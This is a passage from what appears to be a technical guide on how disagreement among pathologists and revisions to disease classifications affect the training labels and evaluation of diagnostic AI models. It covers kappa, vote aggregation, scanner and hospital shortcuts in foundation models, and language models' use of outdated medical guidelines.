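The pathologists did best at the two ends of each scale, partly because a reader can err in only one direction on an end category but in two on a middle one. But this can't be the main reason for the 25% on class II lesions, because 63% of the readings put them in class I. The specialists had trouble with the middle categories too. Before they discussed the breast cases, their separate readings matched their eventual consensus on 97% of the in situ cancers and 80% of the atypia.

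Both collections contained far more borderline cases than a laboratory normally sees. The pathologists also had only one slide per case and couldn't order extra stains or ask a colleague. After adjusting the skin results to the usual mix of cases, Elmore and colleagues estimated that specialists would confirm 83% of diagnoses. For breast biopsies the figure is 92%, according to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*. But the same adjustment lowers agreement on atypia. Specialists would consider about 54% of atypia diagnoses too severe and 9% too mild, and would confirm about 37%. A training set drawn from routine breast reports could therefore match the specialists' diagnoses in over 90% of cases even though they would reject most of its atypia labels.

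Specialists also disagree when grading prostate cancer. *Label Distribution Learning for Automatic Cancer Grading of Histopathological Images* summarises a study by Egevad and colleagues in which 23 experts graded 87 needle biopsies. For 36 biopsies (41%), fewer than two thirds of the experts agreed on a grade.

For the cervix, the difficult distinction is between CIN1 and CIN2, two grades of precancerous change, and it matters because CIN2 is usually the threshold for treatment. In *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies* (Andreassen, Mortensen and colleagues, 2025), a senior pathologist reread 99 biopsies from a Norwegian hospital without seeing the original diagnoses. Reading on a screen, the pathologist raised 9 of the 20 CIN1 biopsies to CIN2 and lowered none of the 20 CIN2 biopsies. The hospital's procedure may explain part of this difference, because a second pathologist had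 to check every original diagnosis of CIN2 or worse before the hospital issued it, whereas CIN1 needed only one reader. A dataset built from these reports would have two opinions behind each high-grade label and possibly only one behind each low-grade label.

### Allowing for chance

Two readers who call most slides "cancer" will often agree even if neither looks at the slides. Kappa (κ) is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

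κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Andreassen and colleagues compared the hospital's original diagnoses with those of EagleEye, a program that grades cervical slides:

| | EagleEye: below CIN2 | EagleEye: CIN2 or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Original: below CIN2 | 28 | 11 |
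| Original: CIN2 or worse | 4 | 56 |

The original pathologists and the program agree on 84 of 99 biopsies, or 0.848. The pathologists chose "CIN2 or worse" for 60 biopsies and the program chose it for 67. If these choices were unrelated, both would choose it for 60/99 × 67/99 = 0.410 of the biopsies, and both would choose "below CIN2" for 39/99 × 32/99 = 0.127. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.537. Kappa is then (0.848 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.67.

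On a widely used scale, set out in *Grade Group accuracy is improved by extensive prostate biopsy sampling*, a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", though these labels are only conventions. In the skin study, two pathologists chose the same class 55% of the time, for a kappa of 0.42. The six pathologists in *Expected impact of MRI-targeted biopsy interreader variability among uropathologists* reached 0.9 on whether a prostate biopsy contained cancer and 0.7 on whether the cancer was Grade Group 3 or higher.

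Agreement also depends on how finely the researchers divide the scale. If Elmore and colleagues had merged their two lowest classes of skin lesion, agreement between two pathologists would have risen from 55% to 64% without anyone changing a diagnosis.

### When every reader is right 85% of the time

Suppose each case has a correct yes-or-no answer, and two readers each give that answer 85% of the time. If they err independently, both are right on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of cases and both are wrong on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so they agree on 74.5%.

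A perfect model would score only 85% against either reader. The reader would have made the errors in the other 15% of cases, but a developer might blame the model. A model that copied the first reader exactly would score 100% against that reader and 74.5% against the other. The copy would therefore beat the perfect model if the first reader also supplied the test answers, but lose to it if the second reader supplied them.

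Kappa for these two readers depends on the share of cases that are positive. If half are positive, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.49. If only a tenth are positive, chance agreement rises to about 66% and kappa falls to 0.26, even though the readers are just as accurate. Kappas from a screening clinic and a specialist referral centre are therefore hard to compare.

A developer can't infer the readers' accuracy from agreement alone, because agreement also depends on whether their errors are independent. If both readers are always right on the easy 70% of cases and guess on the other 30%, each is still right 85% of the time, but they agree on 85% of cases instead of 74.5%. The concordance studies look more like this, with disagreement concentrated in certain cases.

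### Random error or a different threshold

Two pathologists can disagree because one of them made a random mistake or because they consistently use different criteria. Random mistakes are unrelated to what is on the slide, so the noise they add tends to average out in a large enough dataset. But if a pathologist always calls crowded glands cancer, a model can learn that pattern from the labels.

Repeat readings help to separate random errors from fixed habits. If the readers in the 85% example err at random each time, each agrees with their own earlier answers on 74.5% of cases, the same rate as with a colleague. If all their errors come from fixed habits, each agrees with themselves on every case but still agrees with the colleague on 74.5%. The gap between self-agreement and agreement with others therefore indicates how much of the disagreement is stable.

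In the skin study, 118 pathologists read the same glass slides again at least eight months later, in a new order and without knowing that they had seen them before. They disagreed with their own first reading 33% of the time, while two different pathologists disagreed 45% of the time. This suggests that most of the disagreement comes from inconsistency within each reader, and a smaller part from stable differences between readers. Class II was again the least consistent. On the second reading, pathologists kept only 35% of the lesions they had first put in that class and relabelled 10% as invasive melanoma.

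The direction of the disagreements can also suggest whether experts use different thresholds. In the cervical study, the senior pathologist read every slide both under the microscope and on a screen, at least four weeks apart. The two sets of readings agreed on whether the lesion was CIN2 or worse in 94% of biopsies, and the few changes went both ways. Agreement with the original diagnoses was 90%, and the senior pathologist raised 11 biopsies to CIN2 or worse but lowered only one below CIN2. (The percentages fit a total of 97 biopsies, although the paper's tables cover 99.) The senior pathologist seems to have used a lower threshold for CIN2, though the hospital's second check on high-grade diagnoses probably contributed to the imbalance.

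EagleEye may have learned that threshold. Many of its training labels came from the same senior pathologist, and it matched this pathologist's diagnoses on 89% of the biopsies and the original diagnoses on 85%. The study is too small to show whether it did, since the margins of error for the two kappas overlap widely.

Larger panels give stronger evidence of stable differences. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues had eight experts read the same 792 suspicious skin lesions from eight German hospitals. One expert diagnosed melanoma in situ, which is still confined to the surface layer, in 4.7% of the lesions, and another in 18.6%. Random errors are unlikely to produce a fourfold gap across so many shared cases.

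Pathologists' grades also vary widely in routine reports. In one Dutch laboratory, individual pathologists gave the middle grade to between 15% and 77% of their in situ breast cancers, according to *Significant inter- and intra-laboratory variation in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*. They graded different patients' cancers, and the typical pathologist in the analysis had only about 15 cases, so chance must explain some of this range.

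Different national guidelines seem to explain little of the stable differences between readers. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine breast pathologists from the Netherlands, the UK and the US graded slides from 425 women. Their kappa was 0.50, and it rose only to 0.53 after adjustment for national guidelines. Readers who follow the same written criteria can evidently still apply them quite differently.

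Repeat readings can't reveal an error that everyone shares, because each reader makes it both times.

### Turning several opinions into a label

When several pathologists have read a case, the developer has to decide what to train on. Suppose five of eight call a lesion cancer.

| Method | Label for this lesion | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | "Cancer" or "not cancer", depending on who read it | That reader's threshold |
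| Majority vote | "Cancer" | The threshold in the middle of the panel |
| Adjudication | Whatever the readers agree on after discussion | The panel's joint interpretation of the criteria |
| Full distribution of votes | 0.625 | The chance that a reader like those on the panel would call it cancer |

Majority voting removes random errors well. If three independent readers are each right 85% of the time, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. But if each reader reaches 85% by being right on every easy case and guessing on the rest, the majority is still right only 85% of the time, because a majority of three guesses is no more accurate than one guess. Voting also treats a five-to-three split the same as a unanimous verdict.

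The rule for breaking ties in a vote can bring one expert's threshold back into the labels. In the melanoma study, at least five of the eight experts agreed on 720 lesions. For the other 72, Haggenmüller and colleagues used the answer of the most experienced expert, who diagnosed invasive melanoma most often and melanoma in situ least often. That expert labelled 37 of the 72 invasive and 6 in situ. This one person's opinion decided 34 of the 103 labels (33%) for the thinnest invasive melanomas in the finished dataset. A model trained on the dataset could learn the panel's threshold for thick melanomas but one closer to this expert's for thin ones.

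Adjudication can produce the right label even when most of the experts were wrong at first. One breast biopsy in the 2015 study contained a tiny focus of invasive cancer that two of the three specialists initially missed. A majority vote would have labelled the biopsy in situ, but the specialists recognised the invasion when they met to discuss it. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* trained a classifier on 240 breast slides using labels that three experts had similarly agreed on in meetings and webinars. But the final label no longer shows how much the experts disagreed, and a persuasive colleague may have decided it.

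Having more experts review a case doesn't make up for showing them less evidence. The melanoma panel disagreed with the hospitals' own diagnoses on 15% of lesions, but it saw only slides with the standard stain. One hospital routinely added antibody stains for suspicious cases and required two pathologists to examine every melanoma. The panel disagreed with that hospital on only 6% of lesions, compared with 18% to 19% at the other hospitals with enough cases to compare. Where the panel overruled a diagnosis that was based on extra stains, the original may have been the better label.

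Keeping the full distribution of votes preserves the most information. The developer then trains the model to output 0.625 for the disputed lesion instead of 1. Single labels can teach a model the same probability, but only if a good mix of pathologists read each hospital's slides. The mix matters much less when every slide has several votes. The output is still a prediction of pathologists' opinions, so 0.625 doesn't mean that the patient has a 62.5% chance of a dangerous cancer.

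Multiple readings are expensive, so some developers simulate the disagreement between experts. *Label Distribution Learning for Automatic Cancer Grading of Histopathological Images* took the single grade on each Dutch slide in the PANDA collection and spread it over neighbouring grades with a bell-shaped curve. On the Swedish slides, the resulting model gave the right grade 41% of the time, against 25% for a version trained on the plain labels. The curve evidently made the model less dependent on the exact Dutch grades, but its accuracy was still well below the 70% it had reached on Dutch slides. And because every slide with the same label gets the same curve, the model receives no information about which cases pathologists would dispute. Haggenmüller and colleagues collected that information, with eight readings for every lesion, but they still assign each lesion a single diagnosis.

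### Adamson and Welch's argument

Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, argue that training on pathologists' labels can make diagnosis more consistent without bringing it closer to the truth. Patients and doctors want to know whether a tumour will go on to cause symptoms or death, but a slide shows the tissue at a single moment. Healthcare IT News quotes Adamson and Welch's view that there is "no single right answer" to what constitutes cancer. A program can't learn from pathologists' labels that a lesion they all call cancer is harmless.

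If ten hospitals installed the same program, they would all give the same slide the same diagnosis, but the share of overdiagnosed patients could stay the same. Riboldi, summarising the article, notes that the number could even rise, because faster and cheaper reading may encourage doctors to order more biopsies. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician viewpoint* quotes the article's conclusion: "Machine learning cannot solve the gold-standard problem, but it could further expose it."

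If "truth" means the written criteria, combining opinions can bring labels closer to it, as the majority of three independent readers did in the 85% example. But if it means future harm, adding votes won't correct a mistake that all the voters share. Pathologists' labels still contain some information about how patients fare. In *Inter-observer variability of cribriform architecture and percent Gleason pattern 4*, pathologists agreed only moderately on features of prostate cancers that surgeons had removed, yet each pathologist's higher Grade Groups were associated with more frequent signs of recurrence in later blood tests. A model trained on any one of these pathologists' labels would have learned something about prognosis along with that person's habits.

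Adamson and Welch propose training a program on the opinions of a diverse panel of pathologists. The program would give one of three answers: all the pathologists agree that cancer is present, all agree that it is absent, or they disagree. The pathologist on the case would look more closely at a disputed lesion, which might also be treated more cautiously. In a newspaper article, Adamson and Welch add that patients with a disputed early cancer should be more optimistic than patients whose cancer was obvious to everyone.

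### Objections to an intermediate category

The size of the disputed group depends on the size of the panel. If readers are independent and each is right 85% of the time, a panel of three would disagree on 38% of cases and a panel of eight on 73% of the same cases. Among the real panels, the three breast specialists initially disagreed on 25% of their cases and the eight melanoma experts on 46%, but the two panels read different tissues, and some of the melanoma experts' splits were between diagnoses other than melanoma. Training on the share of votes would avoid most of this problem, because adding readers makes the share more precise without systematically raising or lowering it.

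Pathologists already use intermediate categories, such as atypia in the breast and class II in the skin, and in studies they applied these less reliably than any other category. A new category between "cancer" and "not cancer" would replace one disputed border with two. Some skin pathologists have instead reduced the number of categories. According to *Pre and post-analytical guidelines for the microscopic diagnosis of melanoma*, the 2023 version of the scheme that Elmore and colleagues used has four classes instead of five. It groups highly abnormal moles with melanoma in situ because patients with either need a wider excision. Adamson and Welch could reply that their category is different because the panel's votes define it, so no pathologist has to recognise a "disputed" lesion. But the program would still have to recognise such lesions from the slide, and its own borders could be just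 as unreliable.

Doctors also have to act on a disputed lesion. Breast disease is a continuum, but treatment requires definite categories, according to an editorial on the breast study, quoted in CLP Magazine. An intermediate label is useful only if it comes with a plan, such as another biopsy, a genetic test or a schedule of check-ups. Without one, each doctor will decide whether "disputed" means cancer, and doctors will disagree as the pathologists did.

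The votes can be misleading because disagreement has several causes. A panel of three might split because the lesion is truly borderline, because the slide is poor, or because one reader noticed a small cancer that the others overlooked. The tiny invasive focus in the breast study would have counted as disputed, and the woman's doctors would have been wrong to be reassured by that. Repeat readings would filter out some of the mistakes but take even more of the experts' time. The claim that disputed cancers are less dangerous may well be right on average, but testing it requires following the patients to find out what happened to them.

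## Work out which category the model has learned

Developers who know where their labels came from and how far pathologists disagree still have to find out what the model does with cases that two editions classify differently. These cases are the best guide to the model's learned category, which is the set of cases it groups together, because the editions agree on most others.

### What a mixture of editions produces

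Developers often pool cases from many years, so one training set can contain labels from several editions. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training still moves the output for a lesion towards the share of lookalike images labelled "cancer", because that share minimises the standard loss, called log loss. If the share is q and the output is p, each image labelled "cancer" adds a penalty of −log p and each of the others adds −log(1 − p). The average penalty is

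−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Its slope is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q.

The share q depends on which editions the pathologists used. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, describe changing data with a hidden context that determines how likely each label is for a given input. If the context is the edition e and the input is the image x, then

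P(cancer | x) = the sum over all editions e of P(e | x) × P(cancer | x, e)

P(e | x) is the share of lookalike cases that pathologists labelled under edition e. P(cancer | x, e) is the share of those cases that they called cancer.

Suppose a lesion counts as cancer only under the old edition, and 70% of the labels on similar-looking lesions were made under that edition. If the pathologists always followed the criteria, the model's output for the lesion is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The developer chooses a cut-off to turn this number into a diagnosis. At a cut-off of 0.5, the model classifies the lesion as cancer, which matches the old definition. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 changes the diagnosis to benign, which matches the new definition, without retraining the model.

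Raising the cut-off works only if the revision made the category narrower. A lesion that counts as cancer only under the new edition gets an output of 0.3.

| Cut-off | Cancer only under the old edition (output 0.7) | Cancer only under the new edition (output 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Cancer (old definition) | Cancer (new definition) |
| 0.5 | Cancer (old definition) | Not cancer (old definition) |
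| 0.8 | Not cancer (new definition) | Not cancer (old definition) |

No cut-off classifies both lesions correctly under the new definition, because the one that should now count as cancer has the lower output. A high cut-off selects lesions that are cancer under both editions, and a low one selects lesions that are cancer under either. Neither category appears in any classification. The 2021 edition removed some tumours from glioblastoma and added others, so a model trained mostly on older glioma labels could learn a similar category.

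The formula also has to account for disagreement among pathologists. If 90% of them call a lesion cancer under the old edition and 20% under the new one, the same mixture of labels gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, almost the same output as when everyone follows the criteria. Developers need the label provenance to tell the two situations apart.

The weights in the formula can also vary with the type of lesion. A dataset may have 70% old labels overall, but if a hospital began to biopsy very small lesions only after the revision, most of their labels will be new. The model could then follow the new edition for very small lesions and the old one for larger ones.

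The order of training also affects which category the model learns, and the formula assumes that the developer shuffles all the cases together. Lesort and colleagues note that learning from later data can erase what a model learned earlier. A model trained on old labels and then on new ones will therefore probably follow the new edition more closely than one would expect from the overall mixture.

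### When the slide reveals its age

Besides the lesion, the image x has a colour balance, a sharpness and a pattern of compression, all of which depend on the laboratory and the scanner. If these reveal when the hospital made the slide, P(e | x) will differ between two images of the same lesion.

Suppose the training set has 1,000 similar-looking images of the lesion that counts as cancer only under the old edition. An old scanner produced 700 of them, and 680 of those have old labels. A new scanner produced the other 300, and 20 of those have old labels. Old labels still make up 70% of the total, but the ideal output is now 680/700 = 0.97 for an image from the old scanner and 20/300 = 0.07 for one from the new scanner. The model therefore gives the same lesion opposite diagnoses depending on the scanner.

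Using the scanner would raise a model's score on an ordinary test. On held-out slides from the same archive, a model that uses the scanner matches 96% of the labels for these lesions, compared with 70% for a model that ignores the scanner and always answers "cancer".

Whether a model can do this depends on how much it picks up about a slide's origin. Many pathology programs now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on huge collections of tissue images, most of them without diagnoses. It converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, and developers train a smaller classifier on these. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 small image patches from TCGA, covering five cancers and five medical centres. A simple classifier using the features of one model,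 Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer with 83%.

They also looked at why a classifier made mistakes. The classifier labelled each patch by finding the training patches with the most similar features. In one part of the test, more than 95% of Phikon-v2's closest misleading matches came from the same medical centre as the patch, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

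In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) later tested 20 foundation models on tissue from 34 centres and found the same weakness, sensitivity to technical differences, in all of them. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, reports that the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

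Scanners also leave traces in the images. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) compared scans of the same specimens from several machines. With four of the five foundation models it tested, the images visibly grouped by scanner and not by specimen. But scanners probably don't explain the TCGA result. TCGA digitised its slides through a central programme, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), so much of the signal there must come from how each hospital prepared and stained the tissue. Rescanning an old slide on a new machine would not remove that signal.

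A trace of the hospital in the features does no harm unless the classifier uses it. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether classifiers do so, using six foundation models and four diagnostic tasks, each with slides from two hospitals. They kept the number of training slides fixed and varied how strongly diagnosis was associated with hospital, from not at all to completely. In the test slides, the two were never associated. As the association in the training slides grew stronger, test accuracy fell across models and tasks, though two models held up well on one of the breast cancer tasks. ComBat, a standard statistical correction for hospital effects, made the results worse in 34 of 48 comparisons.

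These experiments are indirect evidence about editions. Carretero and colleagues gave their models a shortcut that worked for every slide, because one hospital supplied more of one diagnosis. An era cue helps only with the affected lesions, so it improves a model's accuracy less and takes more examples to learn. The studies also tested hospitals and scanners, not dates. Still, hospitals replace their equipment, and pooled datasets often combine hospitals whose slides come from different periods, so a model that can identify the hospital can probably often identify the era too.

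### Equal scores, different categories

A test underspecifies a model if models with the same score on it can behave differently on other cases. A developer who picks the model with the top score therefore cannot tell from the score how it will behave on those cases.

De Jong and colleagues found that a simple classifier identified the cancer almost equally well from two models' features, with 82.9% accuracy for Phikon and 83.0% for its successor, Phikon-v2. The team's robustness index, which divides the number of close neighbours with the same cancer by the number from the same hospital, was 0.84 for Phikon and 0.74 for Phikon-v2. The newer model's features therefore depended more on the hospital, which the accuracy figures don't show.

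*Contrastive fine-tuning* provides a cleaner comparison because it reports results for the same models before and after retraining. The researchers retrained a small part of each of seven foundation models so that the model would produce similar features for the same tissue under different scanners and stains. They measured the effect with another robustness index, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when images from the same hospital cluster together despite having different diagnoses. Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.47 to 0.84, and the other six models also improved. Yet the average accuracy of a simple classifier on the same data changed by no more than 0.005 for any model, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the improvement.

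Differences in calibration can change a diagnosis even when differences in features do not. The same paper cites a controlled study of identical slides on different scanners, in which AUC stayed largely stable but the output probabilities shifted. If a new scanner lowers every output by 0.1, AUC stays the same because the ranking does not change, but a lesion that scored 0.55 now scores 0.45 and falls below a cut-off of 0.5.

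The more cases a revision changed, the more easily a test can show which edition a model follows. In *[18F]FDG PET/CT in the Preoperative Diagnostic and Staging of Lung Cancer*, the ninth edition of lung cancer staging changed the main stage of 1 of 99 patients, so a model that followed the eighth edition perfectly would score 99% against the ninth. The effect was much larger for endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb. *Analysing the clinical outcomes between FIGO 2009 and 2023 staging* reports that the 2023 rules moved 65 of 192 early cancers from stage IA or IB to stage IIC. A model that still followed the 2009 rules would be wrong on 34% of that group, and an ordinary test would detect the error.

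### Four tests for a trained model

The simplest test is to score the affected cases separately. The developer takes cases whose labels differ between the two editions and counts how often the model matches each edition. If it matches the old edition on 15 of 20 cases, this is unlikely to be luck, since a model guessing between the two would match the old edition at least that often only about 2% of the time. Finding 20 such cases can be hard. At the rate in the lung study, it would take about 2,000 patients, so developers will often have to search for affected cases deliberately.

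The developer should count narrowed and widened categories separately, since a model with a high cut-off can follow the new edition on one and the old edition on the other. Raw outputs near 0.7 on every affected lesion are consistent with a mixture of the two editions, while a split between very high and very low outputs suggests that the model uses another cue.

This test shows which edition the model's answers match on these cases at this cut-off, but not why they match. The model might label a glioblastoma that looks mild under the microscope as low-grade because its training labels were old, or because the slide doesn't contain enough information to recognise the tumour under any edition. The match also may not hold at another hospital.

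To find out whether the equipment affects the model's answer, the developer can change the era cues while keeping the lesion the same, most directly by scanning one glass slide on both an old and a new machine. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) explains that focus, compression and colour processing can change a model's features even when the slide is the same, and that comparing scans of the same tissue removes most of the biological differences that complicate comparisons between hospitals.

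The public PLISM collection shows how to do this on a larger scale. It contains thin slices from a block with 46 types of human tissue, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. *Contrastive fine-tuning* used it to test whether a model's features could match a patch to the same spot in another image, among 256 candidates. Before retraining, the seven models succeeded 75% to 98% of the time across scanners but 56% to 83% across stains. Part of that gap arises because each stain needs its own slice, and neighbouring slices don't contain exactly the same cells. A scanner test therefore keeps the lesion more constant than a stain test does. To test for editions this way, a developer would have to rescan or restain affected lesions.

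If the diagnosis changes between scans, the equipment influences it. The model may be switching between editions of the classification, or the new scanner may lower all of the model's outputs. A comparison with borderline lesions that the revision didn't affect would help to separate these explanations. Suppose the output for affected lesions falls from 0.9 to 0.2 on the new scanner, while the output for the other borderline lesions falls by only 0.05. A general drop can't explain that difference, so the model has most likely linked the scanner to the edition.

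If the diagnosis stays the same, that rules out only the cues that changed. The thickness of the slice and the chemicals that preserved the tissue haven't changed, so the model could still be relying on them. Recolouring the image with software, known as stain normalisation, is an even weaker test. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* found that it doesn't remove the information in the features that identifies the hospital.

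The developer can compare the original model with models trained separately on the old and new labels, using one set of cases labelled under both editions and keeping everything else the same. If the original behaves like the old-edition models and not the new-edition ones on cases that the revision reclassified, the old labels are a plausible explanation. If even the new-edition models can't recognise those cases, the images may not show the feature that now defines the category, and the original model's errors are weak evidence of which edition it learned.

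Both groups must contain the same cases, because comparing a model trained on slides from 2005 with one trained on slides from 2023 would mix the effect of the edition with changes in patients, stains and scanners. Training starts from random settings, so the developer needs several models for each edition to see how much they differ by chance. Two models can also agree on every affected case for different reasons. A comparison like this could check Abbad Andaloussi and colleagues' prediction that models trained on popular MRI collections will give diagnoses from the 2007 edition.

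A developer can extend the design by training on mixtures with 25%, 50% and 75% old labels, an approach borrowed from Carretero and colleagues. For a lesion that is cancer only under the old edition, the formula predicts outputs of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Large departures from these values would show that the model had too little data, couldn't distinguish the affected lesions from others, or had learned a cue to the edition. The developer could then repeat the training with the edition linked more and more closely to the scanner, to find how strong the link must be before the model uses it.

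In the last test, the developer freezes the network, extracts its features for a set of cases with both labels, and fits two small classifiers (often called probes) to them. One probe predicts the old label and the other predicts the new one. The developer then tests both on affected cases that neither has seen. If both do well, the features contain enough information to apply either edition, and replacing the model's final step may be enough to update it. If only the old-edition probe does well, the new category may depend on information that the features lack or that a simple classifier can't extract from them.

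A successful probe shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. The 99.3% accuracy in identifying medical centres in de Jong and colleagues' study didn't by itself show that the centre affected any diagnosis. Their analysis of errors and Carretero and colleagues' experiment linked the centre to the diagnoses.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026) used features from breast cancer slides to predict the activity of groups of genes in 284 patients. For immune genes, the predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the measured activity, but predictions from 54 simple cell counts reached 0.52. The researchers ruled out scanner effects for these genes because technical data alone predicted nothing, but most of the predictive accuracy didn't require a foundation model. For another group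 of genes, the features didn't detectably improve on predictions based on how much of the slide was tumour, connective tissue or dead tissue. A new-edition probe needs similar controls. For instance, if curators could relabel only recent cases, the probe might learn to recognise recent slides.

Removing the suspected information is a stronger check than detecting it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes a method that makes the hospital much harder to identify from frozen features while maintaining or improving disease classification. A developer could apply it, retrain the final classifier on the same labels, and see whether the diagnoses of affected cases change. A change would suggest that the classifier had relied on the hospital. It could also mean that the method removed some biological information, because hospitals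 see different patients and the two kinds of information are never perfectly separate.

Even together, the four tests can't identify a biological state. They only compare the model with two editions, so a model that tracks something else will still match one of them better. The activity of the CRNDE gene, for instance, looked like a marker of glioblastoma until the labels changed.

### Language models and superseded guidelines

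A language model's training text was written over many years, so it usually includes several editions of the classification, along with articles, textbooks and patient reports that use them. The mixture formula is still useful if x is the prompt. A question that mentions "glioblastoma multiforme" resembles text from before 2021, while "glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype" resembles newer text. The wording could therefore play the same role as the scanner and determine which edition the model applies.

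In *Intra-axial primary brain tumor differentiation*, Nakaura, Uetani and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models the written MRI findings for 137 brain tumours and asked each for up to five possible diagnoses. The models, all available by March 2024, often used older classifications, so the researchers had to convert the answers. In the 86 cases of glioblastoma or astrocytoma, only two models mentioned IDH, one in two cases and the other in one. In a sample answer, GPT-4 listed "glioblastoma multiforme" and "anaplastic astrocytoma", terms the 2021 edition had replaced.

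Old vocabulary doesn't prove that a model would apply the old criteria if it had the genetic results. The models had only a description of a scan, which doesn't include the result of an IDH test, and the prompt asked for a concise list. The radiologist's answer in the sample case was "high-grade glioma (GBM)", which also didn't mention IDH.

A better test covers points on which two versions of a guideline differ. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 such multiple-choice questions from real revisions across medicine. Each had one current answer, one outdated answer, two answers that matched neither version, and "I don't know". GPT-5, by now an old model, chose the current answer 70.7% of the time. Most of its wrong answers were outdated ones: it chose the outdated answer 15.1% of the time and an answer that matched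 neither version 2.9% of the time.

The models knew recent guidelines less well than older ones, but accuracy fell gradually with guideline year and didn't drop sharply at each model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text. That would fit the mixture formula, with each edition's weight depending on how much has been written about it. But when explicitly asked for the older version of a guideline, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as on the current version, so old text evidently doesn't dominate just because there is more of it.

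The researchers also varied the date while keeping the medical question fixed. For guidelines with exactly two versions, they asked whether a statement agreed with the most recent guideline as of each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that had learned both versions and their dates would switch its answers in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern. The test is strict, because each case involves 54 answers and a few stray ones may be enough to fail it. Even so, naming a year is an unreliable way to make such a model use a particular version.

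Supplying the new guideline in the prompt helps, but the model may still fail to apply it. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), a model may keep to what it learned in training, or it may defer too readily to a supplied text that is wrong. Search tools can add to the difficulty by returning several versions at once. In Guan and colleagues' tests, one set of tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 points and another lowered it by 3.2. In one of the failures, the model had found the right guideline but also retrieved web pages that may have contradicted it.

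*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, 177 of which concerned diagnosis. Each model received the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, so it did not need to search. Another language model graded the answers. The best performer, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions, but only 77.9% of its answers included every relevant consequence of the change. Overall, 91.6% of its answers were clinically correct, so many of the incomplete ones were not wrong.

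Most of these failures seem to be omissions or misstatements rather than repetitions of an old edition. Qwen3-4B, a small model whose errors the researchers studied in detail, applied 58.5% of the revisions fully. It kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers and blended old and new advice in 4.5%. More often, it left out a condition or misstated how strong the recommendation was. In a classification, an omission can matter as much as outdated content. A model that learns the genetic criteria for glioblastoma but drops the requirement that the tumour has no IDH mutation would put some patients in the wrong category under either edition. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritise the revised evidence reduced the outdated content to 4.3% but didn't significantly increase the share of revisions it applied fully.

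Further training can also move a model towards a newer standard. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on current US cancer guidelines. Its accuracy on 1,992 questions about current cancer staging rose from 57.6% to 64.8%. Its score fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on a set of lung cancer questions with a largely outdated answer key.

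Two other results make it unlikely that the score fell because training had damaged the model. On liver cancer questions from the same older benchmark, where the guideline hadn't changed, the score rose from 63.1% to 82.1%. On the lung cancer cases in the current staging test, it rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. The model seems to have moved away from the old lung guideline and towards the new one. But one lung test covers staging and the other covers guideline decisions, so the evidence would be stronger if both had used the same cases with an old and a new answer key.

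A high score on the outdated answer key doesn't show that a model lacks current knowledge. GPT-5.4, without special training, scored 82.1% on the outdated lung questions and 65.1% on current staging, slightly above the updated Qwen model. It may have learned both standards and apply one or the other depending on the question.

Developers can adapt the affected-case test to find out which category the model has learned. They would describe the same findings in each edition's vocabulary and in neutral terms, then ask for a diagnosis with no edition named, with each edition named, and with each edition's text supplied. Only cases on which the editions differ should count. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that GPT-4o sometimes followed guidelines published after its release, partly because the new versions had kept recommendations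 from the old ones. If the diagnosis changes with the vocabulary while the findings stay the same, the model has not learned a single category, and its answer depends partly on the referring doctor's choice of terms.

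## Decide whether a revision corrected old labels or defined a new category

A developer who finds that a model follows an old edition of the classification still has to decide whether that is a fault. If the revision corrected a mistake about a disease, the old labels are errors, and the developer should fix or drop them. If the revision defined a new category, the old labels were correct for a different category, so the developer should keep them under the old edition and record the new labels separately.

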